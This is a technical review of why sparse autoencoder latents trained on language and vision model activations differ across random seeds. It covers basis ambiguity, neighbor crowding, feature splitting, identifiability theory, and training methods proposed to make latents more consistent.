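Suppose a concept's activations are spread evenly around a circle in a plane of activation space. One SAE covers the plane with three latents whose directions are 120 degrees apart. A second SAE has the same latents, with both encoder and decoder rotated by 60 degrees. Its loss on any activation equals the first SAE's loss on that activation rotated back by 60 degrees. Because the activations are spread evenly, the two SAEs have the same average loss, and the random initialization determines which one a training run learns.

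Two SAEs can each learn three latents that span the same plane, with every direction in one SAE 60 degrees from its nearest counterparts in the other. The cosine similarity is then only 0.5, so by the usual rule all three latents have disappeared. This is an example of *basis ambiguity*, in which the data determine the subspace but not the directions within it.

The two SAEs tie because the activations are spread evenly. If the activations instead formed three clusters, one along each direction of the first SAE, the first SAE would need one active latent per activation and the second would need two. The sparsity requirement would then favour the first SAE, and every run should find it.

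Gerasimov and colleagues looked for signs of basis ambiguity in their GPT-2 SAEs. They put the decoder directions of the unstable latents into a matrix, computed its singular values $\sigma_k$, and calculated their effective rank

$$\text{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

The effective rank is $n$ if the directions spread evenly over $n$ dimensions, and lower if they favour some of those dimensions. For sets of equal size, the effective rank was about 498 of the 768 dimensions for unstable latents and 620 for stable ones. For latents that returned in at most 1% of runs, it was 451.

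The researchers then took the main singular directions of one SAE's unstable latents and measured how much of another SAE's unstable latents those directions captured. They captured nearly as much in the second SAE as in the first, so the subspace recurs even though the individual latent directions do not.

This evidence is weaker than it may sound. A 500-dimensional space has far more dimensions than a plane, and two SAEs trained on the same activations will tend to favour the same high-variance dimensions anyway. Random directions drawn with the activations' covariance, like those Korznikov and colleagues used for initialization, might also share a subspace across draws.

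A second test by Gerasimov and colleagues is harder to explain this way. They trained a linear classifier to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions alone, then applied it to an SAE trained from a different seed. It did almost as well on the second SAE, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) between 0.67 and 0.73, depending on the cut-off for calling a latent unstable. If a tenth of the latents are unstable, labelling every latent unstable would score 0.18. The decoder directions of unstable latents therefore lie in a recognisable part of the space that contains few of the SAE's other latents, and this part is the same in each run.

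### What the synthetic model leaves open

To test whether low-dimensional structure is enough to cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial activations in 32 dimensions. Each activation was the sum of eight features chosen from 100. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. They trained TopK SAEs on this data from several seeds. The 80 general features reappeared nearly every time and matched the true directions almost perfectly, but the features in the plane had a reappearance probability of about 0.25. The two groups also differed in this way with other plane-like blocks and sparsity levels.

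The low figure is odd, though, because every direction in a plane is within 45 degrees of one of four evenly spaced directions. The table gives the chance that a latent has a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 when the other SAE's directions are placed at random in the same subspace.

| Dimensions of the shared subspace | One direction in the other SAE | Twenty directions in the other SAE |
|---|---|---|
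| 2 | 25% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 15% | 96% |
| 5 | 6% | 71% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 15% |
| 20 | 0.02% | 0.4% |

If each SAE had put 20 latents in the plane, nearly all of them would have matched, even with random placement. So either each SAE kept only one or two latents there, or the latents pointed partly out of the plane. The second possibility alone would prevent matches if more than 30% of each latent's squared length lay outside the plane and those outside parts were unrelated between seeds, because no pair could then reach a cosine of 0.7. This is compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that the learned subspaces were clearly more similar across seeds than chance, since the subspaces need not be identical. If the synthetic latents do point partly out of the plane, they are unstable partly because each run mixes in different directions from outside it, and not just because each run picks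 a different basis for the plane.

The true features were also still present in the synthetic data. Gerasimov and colleagues selected activations on which exactly one unstable latent fired. If the SAE had the general features right, adding that latent's contribution back to the reconstruction error should leave roughly the true feature from the plane:

$$x - \hat{x} + \hat{g} \approx g,$$

where $\hat{g}$ is what the unstable latent wrote and $g$ is the true feature. They grouped the results into clusters, replaced the unstable decoder directions with the cluster centres, and got much closer to the true directions. So in this model, unlike the evenly filled circle, the data do determine the individual directions and the SAE fails to find them. The procedure isn't a practical fix, because it requires knowing how many features to look for. Freezing the corrected directions and retraining the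 encoder did not improve explained variance either.

Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises from basis ambiguity. The table suggests that such ambiguity is easier to detect when latents share many dimensions. A few dozen latents sharing ten or more dimensions would rarely match by chance, while the same number sharing two or three would nearly always appear to return.

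### Crowded latents return more often

Adding directions to the plane can hide the ambiguity. If six directions spaced 60 degrees apart are rotated by 30 degrees, each original direction has a match in the new set with a cosine of 0.87, even though none of the originals is in that set. All six therefore count as stable at a threshold of 0.7, although the random start still determines which directions an SAE learns.

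*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* mainly finds that latents with close neighbours return more often than isolated ones. The researchers had expected the reverse. They reasoned that every run would have to find an isolated direction, while directions in a crowded region could rotate from one run to the next.

One study trained three TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents each on Pythia-70m, using different random seeds. It counted a latent as stable if it had a match in both other SAEs and unstable if it had a match in neither, and excluded latents with only one match. It then tried to predict a latent's label from six statistics that can be computed from a single SAE: how often the latent fires, how strongly it fires when active, how much the reconstruction error rises without it, the length of its encoder vector, its encoder bias, and *neighbor crowding*, which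 is the average cosine similarity between its decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbors in the same SAE.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All six statistics | 0.87 |
| Neighbor crowding | 0.82 |
| Contribution to reconstruction | 0.80 |
| Mean activation | 0.78 |
| Encoder vector length | 0.61 |
| Activation frequency | 0.61 |
| Encoder bias | 0.55 |

Crowding is the best single predictor, but the other predictors contain much of the same information. Dropping crowding lowers the full score by 0.032, slightly less than dropping mean activation does.

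A classifier fitted on Pythia-70m scored about 0.85 on Pythia-160m, almost the same as one fitted on Pythia-160m itself. On GPT-2 small, with the statistics rescaled to GPT-2's own averages and spreads, it scored 0.77, against 0.82 for one fitted on GPT-2. Without rescaling it scored 0.41, worse than chance, because the contribution to reconstruction varied 142 times as much in GPT-2 and outweighed the other statistics. Someone with a single SAE could therefore get a rough stability score for each latent without training more SAEs with different seeds, as long as a classifier from a similar model exists.

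Crowded latents may really return, or they may only find something close by. In one test of this, the researchers rotated the second SAE's decoder at random in the full 512-dimensional space. No latent then had a match above 0.7, and crowding no longer predicted which latents came closest. Crowding therefore does not predict matches merely because of how densely each dictionary fills the whole space. The planar explanation remains possible, because rotating the full space also moves the shared plane. A better control would rotate the directions only within a subspace that both SAEs share.

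The second test compared activations. The median correlation between a stable latent's activations and those of its best match in the other SAE was 0.90. The correlation was at most 0.03 with the second-best match, with the latent's nearest neighbour in its own SAE, and with a random latent that fired equally often. The full classifier's AUROC stayed at 0.87 when a match required an activation correlation of at least 0.5.

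The best-match correlation of 0.90 could also arise if the latents were arbitrary directions in a plane. Suppose the concept in the plane is rare, its activations lie evenly around the circle when it does occur, and the SAE writes each one using the two nearest of its six directions. Turning the six directions by a random angle typically leaves the best match 15 degrees away and the second-best 45 degrees away. Their activations would then correlate with the original latent's at about 0.93 and 0.50, and the nearest neighbour in the same SAE would correlate at 0.28. The best match is as good as in the real SAEs, but the other two correlations are far above the measured 0.03, so most stable latents in these SAEs do not behave like arbitrary directions in an evenly filled plane. Agreement was also highest among the most crowded latents, at 0.95 against 0.87 for the most isolated, which is hard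 to explain if crowding only makes accidental matches more likely.

The researchers suggest that crowded regions hold important concepts that every run represents with several latents, while isolated latents are quirks of the initialization. Alternatively, isolated latents may be poorly trained. A random direction in 512 dimensions has a cosine below 0.2 with nearly all of 8,192 others, so a latent that has hardly moved from its starting position will be isolated and will match nothing in another run. The results over time fit this explanation fairly well. After 50 million tokens, only 15% of the labelled latents were stable, and the six statistics predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.94. By 1 billion tokens, 76% were stable and the AUROC had fallen to 0.87. Measuring how far each latent had turned from its starting direction would show whether crowding still helps predict stability once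 poor training is accounted for.

Crowding is also compatible with the result of Gerasimov and colleagues that unstable latents occupy fewer dimensions, because unstable latents can be both isolated from one another and confined to a somewhat smaller space. Reducing the space from 620 dimensions to 500 raises the typical cosines between random directions by only about a tenth. A stable latent in a group of related latents, such as those for different kinds of legal text, can have much nearer neighbours than this increase would produce.

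### More features than latents

An SAE with a fixed number of latents has to leave some features out, and different runs may leave out different ones. Leask and colleagues swapped latents between SAEs of different sizes and showed how much the smaller one misses. They call a latent in the larger SAE *novel* if the smaller SAE has nothing similar, and a *reconstruction latent* if it covers information the smaller SAE already has. Between GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger SAE's latents fell below the similarity threshold and so counted as novel.

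One of the 657 latents fires on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. On inputs where it fires, the smaller SAE's squared error rises by 0.59 (from 2.70 to 3.29), while the larger SAE's rises by 0.29. The 657 latents showed a similar pattern on average, so the smaller SAE was missing information and not just dividing it up differently.

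Reconstruction latents have to replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE, so Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents whose cosine similarity passed the threshold and swapped each linked group as a unit. They added the novel latents first and then swapped the groups, moving step by step from an SAE with 768 latents to one with 12,288. Reconstruction improved on average at both stages. Adding novel latents increased the number of latents active on each input, and swapping decreased it. A larger SAE therefore uses some of its extra latents for new information and the rest to describe information the smaller SAE already captured more sparsely.

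Larger SAEs generally don't agree better across seeds, which suggests that a shortage of latents isn't the main cause of instability. Larger SAEs may fail to agree better because of *feature splitting*, in which a broad latent in a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. For example, Bricken and colleagues described a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, that split into latents for its letters, its digits and encoded ordinary text. Where a broad category has no natural divisions, different runs can split it in different places. Some of the unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues reported look like this. One was described as "words starting with 'Rum', 'mist', and 'of'", and there is no particular reason to expect a second run to repeat that grouping.

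*Composition*, by contrast, merges features into combinations. Leask and colleagues illustrate it with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents, one per colour and one per shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active latents. A dictionary of nine latents, one per combination such as "blue square", can do so with only one. A sparsity penalty therefore favours the second dictionary, even if colour and shape are independent in the data.

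An SAE with seven latents can keep the six latents for single colours and shapes and add one for a combination, which saves an active latent whenever that combination appears. If all nine combinations are equally common, all nine choices are equally good, and two runs will pick the same one only one time in nine. However, if the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and equally long, "blue square" has a cosine of 0.71 with "blue". This passes the usual threshold, so the "blue square" latent counts as having returned even in a run that has only "blue". A combination of three such features has a cosine of 0.58 with each of them and would count as lost, although the other SAE can represent the same inputs with three latents instead of one.

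Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are combinations of simpler ones by training a *meta-SAE*, an SAE that takes another SAE's decoder directions as input instead of a model's activations. It had 2,304 *meta-latents* and represented each of the 49,152 decoder directions in a GPT-2 SAE with about four of them. A latent for Einstein split into meta-latents for scientists, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby split into ones that included sport, Ireland and words starting with R. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

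The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary small SAEs. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE performed only slightly worse. So a second run without an Einstein latent may still capture much of the same information in other latents, such as those for scientists and Germany.

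The second SAE may not carry all the information in a lost latent. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so much of each latent was not a sum of the meta-SAE's pieces. The meta-SAE is also randomly initialized, so a different seed might produce different pieces. A more direct test for a particular lost latent is to run the second SAE on the inputs where that latent fired and check whether the reconstruction error is unusually high. High error would suggest that the second SAE is missing information, as with "make sure", while low error would suggest that it divides the information differently.

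### When a sparse dictionary is unique

The planar example raises the general question of *identifiability*, or whether the data determine the features. Mathematicians studied this question for sparse dictionaries long before SAEs. It has two parts. The first is whether an activation has only one sparse description in a given dictionary, and the second is whether only one dictionary fits the data.

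*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) reviews a condition based on the *spark*, the smallest number of directions in the dictionary that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than $2m$, no activation has two exact descriptions that each use at most $m$ directions. Subtracting one description from the other would give a combination of at most $2m$ directions that adds up to zero, which is impossible when the spark is greater than $2m$. In a plane, any three directions are dependent, so the spark is at most 3 and uniqueness holds only for $m = 1$. For 16,384 directions in general position in 768 dimensions, the spark is 769, so exact descriptions that use at most 64 directions are unique.

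But SAEs do not reconstruct activations exactly, and an approximate description can have many near-equals. Guarantees that tolerate error usually require low *coherence*, which is the largest absolute cosine $\mu$ between any two directions in the dictionary. A standard condition is

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2m-1}.$$

For 64 active latents, $\mu$ would have to be below 0.008. No dictionary of that size can manage this, because among $M$ directions in $d$ dimensions some pair must have an absolute cosine of at least

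$$\sqrt{\frac{M-d}{d\,(M-1)}},$$

or 0.035 for 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions. The guarantee could therefore cover at most 14 active latents, even with perfectly arranged directions. A single pair of latents with a cosine of 0.5 reduces that to one. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it doesn't prove that the descriptions are ambiguous, only that this theory offers no assurance that they are unique.

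The requirement gets stricter as more latents fire at once, which fits the general finding that a higher $k$ makes TopK SAEs less stable. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, 64% of latents were stable at $k$ = 64 and only 3% at $k$ = 256. Most latents at $k$ = 256 were dead, so this setting is a poor test of the theory, but only 16% of the live ones were stable.

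The encoder is another obstacle. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that finding the best sparse description is hard even when the dictionary is known and fixed. An SAE's encoder uses one matrix multiplication and a threshold, which is probably too simple to find the solutions that the classical guarantees describe. A trained SAE may therefore learn directions that suit its encoder's limitations, and these may differ from the ones an ideal method would recover.

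*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* cites a 2025 result that a TopK SAE with exact sparsity and zero reconstruction error has unique features, apart from their order and scale. The result does not apply to the main GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues, which leave 11% of the variance unexplained.

Ghosh and colleagues prove a theorem about SAEs trained on different amounts of data. The theorem allows for error, but it assumes identifiability instead of proving it. It also assumes that both runs use the same objective, that the loss on the training sample approaches the expected loss as the data grow, and that training approaches the best possible loss on its sample.

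The proof shows how these fit together. Let $R(\theta)$ be the expected loss of an SAE with weights $\theta$, and $R^\star$ the lowest possible value. Let $a$ be the largest gap between sample loss and expected loss for any SAE, and $\eta$ the amount by which training misses the best loss on its sample. The trained SAE $\hat\theta$ then satisfies

$$R(\hat\theta) \le R^\star + 2a + \eta .$$

The $2a$ appears because the argument switches between sample loss and expected loss twice, once for the trained SAE and once for the best one. Suppose that any SAE whose directions are at least $\varepsilon$ away from the best ones has an expected loss of at least $R^\star + \Delta(\varepsilon)$, where $\Delta(\varepsilon) > 0$. Once $2a + \eta$ falls below $\Delta(\varepsilon)$, the trained SAE's directions must be within $\varepsilon$ of the best ones. If this holds for both runs, their directions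 are close to each other.

Two SAEs trained from different seeds on the same billions of tokens share an objective and should have a very small $a$, so their disagreement must come from $\eta$ or $\Delta$. SAE training is not a convex problem, so a run can settle in a good but suboptimal solution, and $\eta$ may never approach zero. The margin $\Delta$ is zero for the evenly filled circle. It is also zero if the best SAE leaves any latent unused, because that latent's direction does not affect the loss. For rare latents, $\Delta$ can be positive but tiny because rotating their directions barely changes the loss. The theorem guarantees nothing about these latents unless $2a + \eta$ is even smaller, so a feature can be identifiable in theory and still differ in every feasible run.

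### Concepts that are not single directions

The margin may also be small because many concepts do not correspond to a single direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied concepts that vary continuously or in a cycle, such as ages, temperatures, colours, years and days of the week. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for each concept formed a curved shape in a few dimensions, with similar values next to each other. Moving an activation along the shape, for example from Wednesday towards Thursday, changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the model appears to use the shape.

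An SAE can represent such a shape in two ways. In *capture*, a small fixed group of latents spans the subspace that contains the whole shape, and their activations act as coordinates. In *tiling*, each latent covers one region, such as a range of years. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an SAE can capture a shape lying in $k$ dimensions if it has $k$ latents that span them and every two directions in its dictionary have an absolute cosine below $1/(2k-1)$. This coherence limit is 1/3 for a plane and 1/5 for three dimensions. The proof applies to an idealised method of choosing activations, not to a trained encoder. It holds for any $k$ directions that span the subspace and meet the condition, so two SAEs can capture the same shape with different directions.

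Trained SAEs did not capture these shapes. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of the Llama model and measured how well the best few latents reconstructed each shape. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction well past the number of dimensions the shape occupies, so the SAEs had spread each concept over many partly redundant latents. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, and so fired for one year in every ten, while others responded to the decade.

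Bhalla and colleagues argue that features vary across seeds because several bases or tilings can represent the same shape equally well. The argument is plausible, but they did not compare seeds to test it. The planar example suggests comparing days of the week with temperatures. Days form seven separate clusters, which should favour one latent per day in every run. Temperatures fill their range more evenly, so the boundaries between latents could vary between runs. If the explanation is right, latents for days should return more often than temperature latents that fire equally often.

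Decoder cosines would be a poor way to find the groups of latents for such a test. Latents that span a subspace together can be perpendicular to each other, and latents that tile neighbouring regions need not point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping latents already known to belong to colours, days or temperatures. Decoder cosine and ordinary correlation failed to recover the groups. Two measures based on which latents fire together did much better. One was the probability that one latent fires given that another does. The other was a statistical model that estimates how strongly two latents promote or suppress each other's firing, after accounting for the rest. This model can also detect tiling, where latents belong together because they almost never fire at the same time.

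## Training choices that make features more stable

Choosing ReLU over TopK makes latents more stable but somewhat worsens sparsity or reconstruction. Most other proposed changes narrow the range of dictionaries that training can reach, in the hope that different runs will end in the same one. Others change the training text or combine latents from several finished runs. These changes often increase agreement between seeds, but this can happen either because the data now determine the features better or only because the method limits how much the runs can differ.

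### Penalising large weights

Jedryszek and Crook add a penalty on the SAE's weights to its usual loss. In the L2 version, the extra term is

$$\lambda_w\big(\lVert W_{\text{enc}}\rVert^2 + \lVert W_{\text{dec}}\rVert^2\big).$$

If the training recipe keeps every decoder vector at length one, the decoder's part of the penalty is constant and the penalty acts only on the encoder. A latent's encoder weights then stay nonzero only if they reduce the reconstruction error by more than they increase the penalty, and the weights of latents that contribute little shrink to zero.

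In tests on TopK SAEs for Pythia-70m, with 16,384 latents and three seeds, the penalty raised the share of living latents that matched in both encoder and decoder from under 2% to about 35%. It also raised the average best-match cosine from at most 0.32 to about 0.7.

The number of shared latents rose much less than the percentage. With 40 latents active per token, 35% of the 1,699 surviving latents is about 600, while 2% of the original 16,384 is about 330. The penalty may therefore have added as few as 270 shared latents while removing more than 14,000 others.

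The SAEs trained without the penalty were also unusually inconsistent, averaging 0.32, not far above the 0.2 that random directions would reach. Short training could explain much of this, as in the early checkpoints of the neighbor-crowding experiments on the same model. If so, longer training might shrink the penalty's advantage.

Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having fewer latents. This is plausible, since EleutherAI found that larger SAEs have a larger fraction of unshared latents. A comparison with an unpenalised SAE of about 1,700 latents would test the idea, but Jedryszek and Crook left that to future work.

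The penalty also made some surviving latents harder to interpret. Jedryszek and Crook sampled 300 living latents from each SAE and obtained valid automatic descriptions for all 300 without the penalty but only 185 with it. When they steered the model with the described latents, the output changed as expected in 13.0% of attempts with the penalty and 6.3% without. Counting every attempt with the 115 undescribed latents as a failure would lower the 13.0% to 8.0%, so the improvement depends heavily on excluding them.

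Other training choices also affect stability. In the MNIST experiment, 22.5% of live latents matched strictly when the encoder and decoder started with the same directions and the decoder vectors were kept at unit length. With the same penalty but different starting directions for the encoder and decoder, 2.9% matched.

### Coupling each encoder direction to its decoder direction

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) defines a latent's *alignment score* as the dot product of its encoder vector $e_i$ and decoder vector $d_i$. In existing SAEs, these scores form two clusters, one of well-aligned latents and one near zero. Latents with higher scores tended to have closer matches in another SAE (r = 0.65), so Brzozowski and Chung require every latent to have a score of exactly 1.

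The value 1 comes from a simple case. Suppose an activation is $x = \alpha d_i$ with $\alpha$ positive, only latent $i$ fires, and there are no biases. Then the latent's activation is $\alpha\,(e_i \cdot d_i)$, so the reconstruction is $\alpha\,(e_i \cdot d_i)\,d_i$. This equals $x$ only if $e_i \cdot d_i = 1$.

To enforce the constraint, training adjusts a free vector $a_i$ and computes the encoder vector from it:

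$$e_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i \cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert^2}\, d_i .$$

Taking the dot product of both sides with $d_i$ gives $a_i \cdot d_i + 1 - a_i \cdot d_i = 1$, whatever $a_i$ is.

The constraint still leaves the encoder a lot of freedom. If $d_i$ is (1, 0), then $e_i$ can be (1, 0) or (1, 3), and the cosine between $d_i$ and (1, 3) is only 0.32. This freedom can help the encoder avoid responding to other features. *Weight tying*, an older method, makes the encoder and decoder vectors equal. In Brzozowski and Chung's tests, it reduced dead latents but made reconstruction worse.

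Aligned training adds no settings to tune, and it improved reconstruction on Pythia-160m and Gemma-2-2B in SAEs with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. In a standard ReLU SAE with 4,000 latents, about 20% of latents were dead, but almost none were dead with aligned training. The clearest drawback was on Gemma, where the sparsest aligned SAEs were slightly worse at isolating a misleading cue so that it could be removed from a classifier.

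For TopK SAEs on Gemma, decoders from different seeds were closer to each other throughout training when the constraint was on. Brzozowski and Chung plot this as a pair of curves but do not quantify the gain. Some of the gain may come from having fewer dead latents. If 20% of an SAE's latents are dead and have an average best-match cosine of 0.1, while the rest average 0.7, the overall average is 0.58. Raising the dead latents' average to 0.7 would bring the overall average to 0.7 without making the other latents more stable.

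They attribute the gain to removing a rotational freedom that lets different seeds produce different but equally good dictionaries. But the constraint does not remove this freedom in the evenly filled plane. Rotating a latent's encoder and decoder vectors together by 60 degrees leaves their dot product unchanged, so both competing SAEs satisfy the constraint and still have the same loss. Aligned training therefore probably does more for latents that ordinary training fits badly than for latents whose directions the data do not determine.

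### Putting the latents in order

The order of the latents is arbitrary in an ordinary SAE. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency*, change the loss so that it depends on the order. Their *ordered SAE* has to reconstruct each activation using only the first latent, then only the first two, and so on. Leaving out the bias, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{\ell} p_\ell\, \Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \le \ell} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert^2,$$

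where the weights $p_\ell$ add up to one. The first latent contributes to every term and the last to only one, so training favours putting the most widely useful latents first. *Matryoshka SAEs*, an earlier design, do the same with a handful of nested groups, which leaves the latents within each group interchangeable.

If the order were reliable, researchers could compare latents by index. Order alone cannot raise the matched cosine score, because matching ignores indices, so any gain must come from the autoencoder learning different directions.

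Wang and colleagues give a theorem that if the data are exactly sparse and have a unique dictionary, any SAE with the lowest possible loss has the true features, sorted by frequency. The theorem cannot hold for every choice of loss weights. Suppose the data contain two equally common features, represented by unit vectors 60 degrees apart, with one present at a time, and the SAE has two latents but can use only one per input. If the latents are the true features, the first one alone misses half the inputs, so the average loss is $0.5\,p_1$, where $p_1$ is the weight on reconstruction from the first latent alone. If the first latent points halfway between the features and handles every input, the squared error is always $\sin^2 30° = 0.25$. When $p_1$ is above 0.5, the blend has the lower loss. Every run could then learn the same first latent even though it represents neither feature.

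In one artificial test with 100 features, ordered SAEs had an average matched cosine of 0.81 with the true features, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary SAE. Their agreement between seeds was 0.66, compared with 0.57. In another artificial test, they were about as consistent as the alternatives but had a higher reconstruction error.

On Gemma-2-2B, the leading latents of ordered SAEs agreed better across seeds than those of Matryoshka SAEs. The advantage reversed somewhere between the first 1,024 and 2,048 latents, and over all 4,096 the ordered SAEs agreed less. Their reconstruction was also slightly worse, possibly because Wang and colleagues tried few settings. The method may suit someone who needs only the first thousand or so latents.

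### Choosing the training text

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that SAEs are unstable partly because their training text is unfamiliar to the model. They therefore used each model to generate the training text for its SAEs, prompting it with only the start-of-text token and sampling about 100 million tokens in most cases. They trained TopK SAEs on this text with two seeds, matched latents one-to-one across the seeds, and counted the matches with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

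Compared with collections of instructions and answers, the model's own text sometimes helped. On Pythia-2.8B, 29% of latents matched, against 13% to 22% for three instruction datasets. On Pythia-1.4B, it beat one of the three by ten percentage points and the other two by only about a tenth of a point. It did not help compared with ordinary web text:

| Share of latents matched across seeds | Model's own text | The Pile | FineWeb |
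|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% |

Cho and colleagues conclude that web text is varied enough to cover what these models have learned. Their method may have another benefit, since in five of seven models it produced a smaller share of latents that fire often on random token strings. For stability, though, broad text similar to the model's training data is the safer choice, and using it avoids having to generate 100 million tokens.

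### Anchoring directions to the data

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict where decoder directions can point. They group a vision model's activations into clusters with the k-means algorithm and store the average of each cluster, its *centroid*, as a row of a fixed matrix $C$. With one decoder vector per row, the decoder is

$$D = WC, \qquad W_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j W_{ij} = 1 .$$

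Each decoder vector is a weighted average of centroids, so it stays within the region the data occupy. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and keeps the centroids $C$ fixed. Because this can be too restrictive, a relaxed version adds a small correction of limited length to each vector.

On DINOv2, the relaxed SAE had an average matched cosine of 0.93 across four runs, against 0.54 for a TopK SAE. Taken at face value, this is the largest gain in stability of any of these methods, and it barely reduced the variance explained (89.3%, against 89.5% for TopK). When Fel and colleagues made collages of known objects, single latents from the relaxed SAE identified the objects with 94% accuracy, compared with 81% for TopK.

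Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that the gain in stability comes from the decoder's initialization instead. In the code that Fel and colleagues published, $W$ starts as the identity matrix, so the decoder starts as a copy of the centroids. Runs that use the same centroids therefore start with identical decoders. The TopK SAEs in the comparison each started with a different random decoder.

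To separate the two explanations, Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same starting centroids without the constraint. They tested it on Fel and colleagues' example, which uses DINOv2 activations from pictures of rabbits, and on layer 6 of Pythia-160m. The distance in the table is one minus the average matched cosine similarity, so lower means closer agreement.

| | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: explained variance | Pythia: distance | Pythia: explained variance |
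|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The shared start produced closer agreement without the constraint than with it. (The paper also reports an archetypal SAE with the constraint switched off, but this is the same model as the TopK SAE with a shared start, so its identical results are not a second confirmation.)

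They then gave archetypal SAEs different random values of $W$, so the decoders started 0.88 apart. In this test, the constraint slowed convergence. After 50 million tokens on Pythia, the archetypal decoders were still about 0.35 apart, while those of ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts were within 0.17 of each other.

Brzozowski and Chung also argue that a large average activation can inflate the cosine scores, because all the centroids share that offset and point in similar directions. The average cosine between different centroids was 0.30 for DINOv2 and 0.36 for Pythia, and it fell to about zero once they subtracted the mean. Fel and colleagues say that they standardised their activations, which would remove the offset, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. An offset of this size is too small to explain a score of 0.93, so the shared start is the more serious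 problem.

These replications are much smaller than the original experiments. They cover one class of image and one layer of one language model, and the Pythia convergence test used 4,096 centroids, while Fel and colleagues used 32,000. Using fewer centroids confines the decoder vectors to a smaller region, which could hurt both reconstruction and convergence. So we don't know how much of the original 0.93 came from the shared start, but the original comparison can't establish that the constraint produced it. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried archetypal SAEs on text activations and could not get competitive reconstruction.

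Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. The fixed start is part of their method, and a team that wants the same dictionary each time will get it. But reusing the random seed of an ordinary SAE has much the same effect, and nobody would take that as evidence that its latents are real. The objection may not affect the good results on collages, which do not depend on agreement between runs. Running the collage test on a TopK SAE that starts from centroids would show whether the constraint is responsible for those results.

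### Pooling latents from several runs

Gerasimov and colleagues keep the training objective unchanged and select latents from several trained SAEs. To remove near-duplicates, they go through the latents one at a time and add a decoder direction to a pool only if its cosine similarity with every direction already there is below 0.7. They then estimate how often each pooled direction reappears among the source SAEs, initialise a new SAE with the 16,384 that reappear most often, and tune it on about 2 million tokens, 0.2% of an ordinary training run.

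The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. An SAE built from the directions that reappeared least did worse than one started randomly and given the same amount of tuning. Four source SAEs were enough to select mostly directions that reappear often, but this still requires training four SAEs to produce one.

Scores on SAEBench changed little. Automatic descriptions became more accurate (from 0.818 to 0.850), and so did concept detection with a single latent (from 0.656 to 0.673). Scores fell slightly on two tests that switch off selected latents, from 0.269 to 0.258 and from 0.107 to 0.090.

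Tuning undid some of the selection. In one run, every chosen direction had a reappearance probability of at least about 0.3 before tuning, but some fell below that afterwards. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions can be useful for reconstruction. It is unclear how far the directions would drift with longer tuning, and the SAE may have remained stable partly because the tuning was too short to move it far from its starting point.

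The rule for removing duplicates can also discard distinct latents. If the latents for "blue" and "blue square" have a cosine similarity of 0.71, the pool keeps only the one that comes first. With only four source SAEs, a latent from one SAE that appears in half of all runs has a one in eight chance of appearing in all three other SAEs, which would make it look perfectly stable. A fairer test would build two pooled SAEs from separate groups of runs, tune both for longer, and compare them.

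Changing the loss was less successful. Gerasimov and colleagues gave more weight to errors in directions where the activations vary little, on the theory that ordinary training neglects those directions. This reduced the share of unstable latents but substantially lowered explained variance.

Simple ensembling keeps all the latents. In the method that Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, call naive bagging, one trains $J$ SAEs from different starting weights and averages their reconstructions. Write $\hat{x}_j$ for the reconstruction from SAE $j$ and $\bar{x}_J$ for the average of all $J$. Expanding the squares gives

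$$\lVert x - \bar{x}_J \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \lVert x - \hat{x}_j \rVert^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \lVert \hat{x}_j - \bar{x}_J \rVert^2 .$$

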